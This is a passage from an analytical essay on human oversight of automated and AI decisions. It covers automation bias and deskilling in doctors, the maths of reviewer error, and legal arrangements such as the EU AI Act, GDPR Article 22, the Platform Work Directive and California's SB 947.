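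*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced doctors but not by specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A hospital would presumably choose specialists to check its AI, but the doctors who benefit most from the AI are the least able to check it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

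Automation bias is the best-known cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

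The AI in that experiment was fake, it was wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient depended on the answers. The size of the drop therefore doesn't carry over to a clinic. But another study that Sánchez describes suggests that an AI also misleads people when it fails to mark a cancer. Ten British radiologists found 71% of a set of cancers without help, but 39% when an AI had examined the same images and failed to mark those cancers.

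Training doesn't reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of those cases. The second group scored 14 points lower (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

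Reviewers also sometimes trust AI too little. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its opinion too little weight. The kidney doctors had the same problem. Reviewers therefore need a way to tell which answers deserve trust, because telling them to be more sceptical or more trusting is not enough.

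It is very hard for a reviewer to improve on a more accurate program without independent information. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer with the same file is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the program is right in 77% of those. If the reviewer always insists on her own answer, accuracy falls to 85%, and if she always defers, she adds nothing. She improves on the program only if she can identify disagreements in which she is more likely than the program to be right. Calling the patient or employer may let her do that, but rereading the same file usually won't. The doctors in Utah's prescription pilot had this problem because they judged each renewal on the information the program had collected.

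Lack of time makes it worse. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. An employer can cut the cost of review c by giving staff less time, but this raises q, and the extra errors usually don't appear in the accounts as the savings do.

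People are bad at watching for rare things, and errors become rarer as the machine improves. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a program makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 50 decisions a day will encounter an error about once every 20 working days.

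When a program is rarely wrong, a human reviewer can introduce more errors than she catches. Suppose the program makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, and the reviewer catches half of them but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. She removes 50 errors and adds 999. The review still makes sense if each error she catches would have done more than about 20 times the harm of a mistaken reversal, as might happen if a reversal only delays a drug by a day and an error poisons the patient. If the two kinds of error are about equally bad, the organisation should send her only the cases with a much higher chance of error.

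### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers usually learned the task by doing it. If a machine takes over, they may lose that ability (deskilling), and q rises over the years even if the software doesn't change.

Sánchez found only one study that directly measured this in doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

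The fall was large for such a short time, but the study was not randomised. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and detection may have been changing for other reasons. Outside experts also pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in total in the second period, so tired doctors could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. The result justifies a better study, but on its own it is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse.

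Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues that Sánchez also describes, an AI of this kind raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always has a working AI could find more adenomas even if its doctors became somewhat worse at finding them without it. The loss matters more when the AI breaks down, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, or when the organisation relies on the doctor to notice its mistakes. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

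### False reassurance and misplaced blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, for the reasons above, and that the policies therefore do harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. Officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who has the final say. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

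A human reviewer can correct a program's departures from a rule, but usually has no power to reject the rule itself. In the Robodebt scheme, for example, the minister restored a manual step in 2017, which made the scheme look more careful but left its unlawful method in place.

A weak human check is better than none only when the reviewer catches more harm than she adds, and when her presence doesn't lead managers to use a worse system or drop other safeguards. A stronger argument for human review is that reviewers do more than improve accuracy. An applicant who has lost a benefit can tell a person about a fact that didn't fit on any form, and a person can explain the decision and answer for it. This is a strong reason to keep people available for appeals and hard cases, but a much weaker reason to have someone approve a thousand files that she has no time to read and whose subjects she never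 meets.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident even though she had little control over the machine, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

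That driver had been watching a video, so the blame was at least partly deserved. Making operators responsible also gives them a reason to pay attention. But blame is fair only if the person could have done better. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, proposed by Sterz and colleagues, that can also be used to judge this. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be fit to act (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. The Tempe driver could have met all four when the trip began, though Uber had given her a monotonous job and no partner. A clerk with 15 seconds per file does not meet the second, even if her contract makes her responsible.

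Doctors face a similar problem. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice from an AI, or for ignoring its advice when it was correct. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Doctors who expect to be held responsible whenever they disagree with an AI may decide that it is safest to agree.

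### Remedies that researchers have tested

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after answering on their own. Overall scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI had been instructed to produce its own answer before considering the doctor's, but there were signs that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway, so its second opinion may not have been fully independent.

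Judging first may still be useful. Doctors in that trial gained by following the AI because it was usually right. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, and the kidney trial, in which every doctor in the AI group answered first, is consistent with this. Wrong suggestions led doctors to change hardly any right answers, but many doctors also kept wrong answers despite correct suggestions. An organisation should therefore use the method where the AI's errors are dangerous and the reviewer is good at the task, and expect reviewers to reject some of the AI's good advice.

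Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first or wait for the suggestion. These methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so employers may struggle to keep them in use.

Explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, so a persuasive one can raise trust without helping reviewers spot errors. Warning reviewers about particular answers may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could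 consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate the model generally was and saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a promising result for a cheap measure. However, the researchers planted the errors, and other models may recognise a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. When two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and the light would then be green despite the error.

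Feedback is also easy to give where outcomes are known. An organisation can tell reviewers each week which of their approvals and reversals were right. It can also mix in test cases with known errors, as a factory tests its inspection camera with cracked parts. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. With test cases, the reviewer sees errors more often and the organisation can measure how many she catches, which it can seldom do from ordinary work. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that feedback would help, but somebody still needs to test this in a randomised experiment.

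The remaining option is to give people and machines different work. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements with a formula reliably beats either alone, because neither can mislead the other. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI should read the X-rays it can classify with high confidence, and that doctors should read the rest and see the AI's result only when they are unsure. The Swedish breast screening trial had good results with a more cautious division, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

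## Oversight rules and arrangements

Lawmakers, regulators and firms have proposed many safeguards for automated decisions. These safeguards can prevent errors, catch them before they do harm, undo them, or make somebody pay for them. In the loss formula L = N × e × [d × r + (1 − d) × h], prevention lowers the number of errors, N × e. Catching errors raises d, the share that somebody notices in time. An easy appeal or a stop control lowers the cost of repair, r, and makes more errors repairable. Liability works indirectly, by giving whoever has to pay for the harm, h, a reason to improve the other numbers.

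| Arrangement | Errors it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Hidden or permanent harm; uses with an unacceptable aim | Any benefit the system would have brought |
| Limit on amounts, doses or speed | Large single errors and correlated errors | Useful actions beyond the limit |
| Testing before release | Frequent errors | Delay, with little evidence about rare errors |
| Approval of each decision | Errors that a reviewer has the information to recognise | Staff time, and a wait even when the decision is right |
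| Live monitoring | Errors that develop slowly | Constant attention |
| Audit of a sample | Faults that affect many cases | Skilled staff; too late for the cases already decided |
| Incident reports | Rare, severe and visible harm | Paperwork, and at least one victim before anybody learns |
| Appeal and reversal | Errors that the victim notices and can wait to correct | Effort by the victim, who may give up |
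| Stop control | Errors still spreading, if the system has a safe state | Lost service |
| Liability | Harm that money can make good and a victim can prove | Legal fees, long waits and overcautious firms |
| Insurance | Losses too large for one firm | Premiums, and less reason to be careful |

### Preventing and catching errors

A ban makes most sense when nobody is likely to notice the error. If software wrongly labels a worker as resentful, she may never learn why she missed a promotion. The EU already bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles blog, 2026), California's AB 1883 will, from January 2027, bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, except for safety. These exceptions allow uses such as detecting drowsy drivers. But a ban can do harm if it leaves a decision to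 people who make worse decisions than the banned tool, as a ban on hiring tests might.

Delaying a system for testing can also cause harm that is easy to miss. If a system would prevent ten serious errors a month, six more months of testing would allow 60 such errors, so the extra testing should be likely to prevent more than 60. Releasing a system in stages, as Utah does with prescription renewals, reduces this harm because some patients benefit while doctors are still checking the results.

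*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report provides real-time oversight. A developer who notices that the program is getting worse across many patients and retrains it provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal duties by using patients' complaints to demand that retraining. The paper proposes judging all three layers by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

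Systemic oversight can work by checking only a small share of decisions. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a week and normally gets 1% of them wrong, but a fault raises the error rate to 5%. An auditor checks a random 200 decisions a week, or 2% of the total, and raises the alarm if at least six are wrong. She will detect the fault within the first week about 94% of the time, and raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of normal weeks. But detecting the fault doesn't help the roughly 500 people who received wrong decisions that week unless somebody then reviews their cases. She would also probably miss a fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

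Incident reports are better suited to such rare errors. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone may have died because of the system. Such reporting depends on candour from people who may fear blame. A hospital that punishes every reported error will probably receive fewer reports without making fewer errors. Since 1976, a US aviation reporting scheme has offered pilots limited protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes.

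### Undoing errors and paying for them

An appeal helps most if the decision has not yet taken effect. If an agency keeps paying a benefit until it has decided the appeal, a claimant with a good case loses nothing, though the agency may not recover all the money from people who were not entitled to it. The Robodebt inquiry proposed a similar pause for disputed debts. A stop control works faster and protects everyone at once, but somebody has to know that something is wrong, and the system needs a safe state to stop in.

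Liability can correct the incentives of an employer that bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a wrongful dismissal does €40,000 of harm, and courts award the full amount, but only a quarter of the victims sue and win. The employer then expects to pay €10,000 per wrongful dismissal. To make the employer expect to pay for the full harm, courts would have to award each successful claimant €160,000, four times her loss. Few legal systems would do so. A regulator could make up the difference by fining the employer for cases nobody brought, without overcompensating any claimant.

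Proving that software caused the harm is often difficult. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) recounts that the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with evidence, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, gives claimants access to some of the maker's evidence, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient poisoned because of a dosing program could therefore use it, but a worker who lost her job because of a rating program could not.

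Bauer also considers a contractual remedy. A client who buys work produced with AI cannot tell whether competent people stand behind it, but the provider can show confidence by promising to pay if the work fails. Let v be the client's loss from a failure and θ the probability that the client can prove it. For the promise to make the client whole on average, the payment L must satisfy

L ≥ v / θ.

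If a failure costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the provider has to pay €20,000 for each proven failure. If the person checking the work relies on the same AI model that produced it, shared errors make failures harder to prove. When the client can prove only 40% of failures, the payment rises to €25,000. American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to pay more than the loss, so the arrangement can't fully work in the United States. In any country, a provider can't credibly promise more than it can pay. The exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026 make this worse, because a small firm without insurance has only its own capital. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose many of the numbers in the payment model for illustration, so it is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it.

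Road traffic law offers a more practical model. Under a British law of 2018, if a car crashes while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to wait while experts argue about the software.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, dismissal, exams, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A program that blocks bank cards over suspected fraud would probably fall outside both annexes, because the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

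Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
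- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The Act does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. A person on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if she has these abilities, and the law leaves the maker and the user to choose an arrangement that fits the risk. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

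Biometric identification has a stricter rule. Before an organisation acts on a match from a face recognition system, two competent people must separately confirm it. If each of them accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent, the two-person check will accept only 9% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. The rule therefore suits decisions in which a false positive is much worse than a false negative, such as whether to detain a stranger. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which make many of the decisions in which a false match does most harm.

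Article 14's weakness is that it requires an ability outsiders can hardly check. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would notice an error. In an experiment Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The trials of doctors trained in AI suggest that knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. A regulator could get better evidence by requiring companies to report how many planted errors their overseers catch, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.

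None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is a fair reason to delay, because companies can't easily prove compliance before the standards exist. Until then, people affected by these systems have to rely on older laws.

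The Omnibus also leaves a large gap for older systems. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. An employer could buy a program for ranking staff in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule spares companies from rebuilding products that work, but it also gives them a reason to release systems early and avoid improving them in ways that would require significant design changes.

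Lawmakers made two other changes that affect oversight. They moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, so a factory robot will instead have to meet AI requirements under the EU's machinery law. They also softened the general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The stricter training duty for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

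### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers older software as well as new. According to Verfassungsblog, it applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

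The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 extended Article 22 to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read the article as a prohibition in principle. The article therefore protects people who have never invoked it.

A right to contest a company's decision is of little use to someone who can't find out how the company reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. A company might tell an applicant how the result would have changed if her data had been different. She can then spot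 errors, such as the company using an old address or confusing her with somebody else.

The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this would replace a general ban on automated decisions with rules that permit them more easily. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). National governments were still discussing that text, so it could change again.

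The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, keeps the general ban only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, organisations can let software decide if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under the Act, a decision is automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

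The British reform shifts protection from preventing errors to correcting them afterwards. This can work well for a refused shop loan, since the customer knows about the refusal and can usually wait a week, but it works badly for a rejected job applicant, because the employer will probably have hired somebody else before a person reviews her complaint.

### Platform workers and other employees in Europe

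The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 has stronger rules for people who find work through apps such as Uber. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam waited years for a comparable result. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

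The directive also requires that reviewers have the authority to override the software, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. Most oversight rules give reviewers a power without addressing what happens to those who use it often. Every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives, and change or stop any system that discriminates or violates rights.

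These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because platforms classify many of their workers as self-employed. But a directive generally binds a private company only through national law, so if a country misses the deadline for adopting that law, a driver there can't normally enforce these rights against a platform in court.

No equivalent EU law covers warehouse and office workers outside platforms. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose one that would require humans to make decisions on matters such as dismissal and discipline. The Parliament can't introduce the law itself. The Commission planned to propose a "Quality Jobs Act" by the end of 2026, and has consulted employers and unions on whether it should cover algorithmic management.

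### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's legislature passed SB 7, a broad bill on workplace algorithms, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reprints his veto message, in which he complained that employers would have to give notice about "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to limits on using customer ratings, which can help a firm reward good workers.

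State senator Jerry McNerney came back with a narrower bill, SB 947, sponsored by the state's union federation. It dropped the advance notice and the limits on customer ratings. The Assembly approved it 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The law also bans systems that infer characteristics such as religion or disability, or that predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

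An employer that relies primarily on software to dismiss an employee must tell her so in a separate written notice in plain language. The employer must also state in the notice that a person corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that she may ask for a description of her own data. The employer may not retaliate against her for using these rights. In a dispute about the human check, once somebody shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules.

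The final law is weaker than the bill that the committee examined in June 2026. The bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system) or with other information, such as evaluations, work samples or witness interviews. The bill would also have given workers a copy of up to twelve months of their data, but the law gives them only a description. The bill covered independent contractors, while the law protects employees. The law therefore probably leaves out many ride-hailing drivers, whose account closures have produced some of the best-known disputes.

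Whether a reviewer uses independent or recycled evidence can decide a case like that of the warehouse worker whose scanner lost its connection. The scanner's log shows twenty idle minutes, so a reviewer who checks it can corroborate the warning. Asking the supervisor would reveal that the scanner was broken. The final law appears to accept either check.

### What employers object to

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would regulate low-risk tools in businesses of every size, raise costs, expose small employers to litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The coalition was responding to the June version, and the final text partly addresses its objections. Employers can still use software to assign shifts or rank applicants without corroboration. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, so individual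 workers can't sue under it.

The complaint about vague wording is stronger. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, pointed out that SB 7 drew no clear line between relying "solely" and "primarily" on a system, and SB 947 uses the same words. If a manager reads a productivity score, glances at two emails and dismisses someone, lawyers could argue for either word or for neither. CDF Labor Law, another employers' firm, advises clients in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) to list every tool that scores or flags workers and to document a trained person's review before any discipline or dismissal. Employers who follow that advice won't need to know exactly where the line is, but they will pay for some reviews that the law doesn't require.

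For dismissals, the time needed for human review looks modest. SmarterArticles cites Amazon's figures showing that the company dismissed about 300 of roughly 2,500 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in about 13 months, or around 23 a month. If a reviewer spent four hours on each dismissal, talking to the worker and the supervisor, the reviews would take about 92 hours a month, a little over half of one full-time job. Warnings are more numerous, so reviewing each with the same care could take much more time.

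An employer might still find it cheaper to ignore the law. If a four-hour review costs $200 and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, the penalty alone makes compliance worthwhile only if the state detects at least 40% of violations, which a labour agency is unlikely to do. The threat of reinstatement, damages and legal fees adds some pressure to comply. A union can also waive the Act if its contract does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

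### When a signature is not a decision

SmarterArticles objects that SB 947 legalises the arrangement Amazon described in 2019, in which a system produces dismissals and a supervisor can override it. The blog calls this "quasi-automation", Ben Wagner's 2019 term for using people to rubber-stamp an automated process. The software still sets the target, measures the worker and proposes the punishment. The reviewer signs off and becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

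This criticism is right about the danger but underrates the law. SB 947 lets the reviewer block a punishment that the software supports but gives her no power to add one. Her mistakes will therefore mostly leave an underperforming worker in the job a little longer, which the employer can correct later. Managers who overrode hiring tests, by contrast, could hire weak candidates or reject strong ones. Workers also learn from the notice that software was involved, which they might otherwise never know, and the burden of proof gives the employer a reason to keep records.

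Whether the reviewer makes a decision depends on what she does before she signs. California could learn more by recording how long reviews take and how often reviewers contact the worker, and by independently rechecking a sample of cases. Without such checks, an employer can satisfy much of the Act by completing a form and having it signed.

### Must a doctor answer for the outcome?

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, give a different reason for keeping people in charge, which concerns what happens after the diagnosis. They accept that AI already matches or beats doctors at diagnosing some written cases and expect it to improve. They make their argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, as described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

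For an 84-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat who often falls, a blood thinner would make a stroke less likely but a serious bleed more likely. The trials behind the guidelines may have included few patients like her, and she may fear disability more than death. Parsons and Rodman argue that such a decision has no single correct answer, that good doctors often depart from the standard choice, and that somebody must be accountable when they do. A doctor who will be held accountable, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They conclude that accountability is the doctor's lasting role, however accurate AI becomes, but that it is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result.

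A firm or a state can be held accountable instead of an individual. In England the National Health Service, rather than the individual doctor, pays for negligence by its staff. New Zealand compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment without requiring them to prove fault. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the company behind an approved self-driving car will be responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for it. Companies and states can usually pay more than a doctor can. A company can also correct a fault in every copy of its software, whereas what a doctor learns from one patient does not correct the same fault in every other doctor.

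This reply works for compensation and for correcting faults, but less well for the choice itself. A company looks at its total losses and may find it cheaper to pay compensation for a few deaths a year than to fix the cause. It may also gain financially from a wrong decision, as when Medicare pays reviewers a share of the spending they prevent. States can be slow to admit a mistake, as Australia was over Robodebt. A small company may have no money left when the claims arrive. In each case, the patient might have nobody to ask why she received this treatment.

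Experiments partly support the incentive argument. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors from automation bias. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not have this effect. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they would be held accountable made no difference, but pilots who already felt accountable made fewer such errors. Feeling accountable can therefore make people more careful, but an organisation can't produce that feeling just by assigning responsibility. Fear of blame may also make people too cautious, as when doctors order needless tests.

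None of this shows that an accountable doctor would choose better than a more accurate AI. Parsons and Rodman's claim is partly moral. They hold that a patient is owed a person who stands behind the decision, and an AI's greater accuracy would not refute that. But their condition rules out many existing forms of human oversight. For example, the Cigna doctors who signed off refusals in bulk had no time to reason about them.

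The argument implies that doctors should sign fewer decisions and spend longer on each. The 84-year-old should be able to discuss the blood thinner with a doctor who will take responsibility for the advice. A company could take responsibility for renewing an allergy pill, provided that the law makes it pay for mistakes, it has the capital or insurance to pay, and the patient can reach someone with the authority to stop the renewal.
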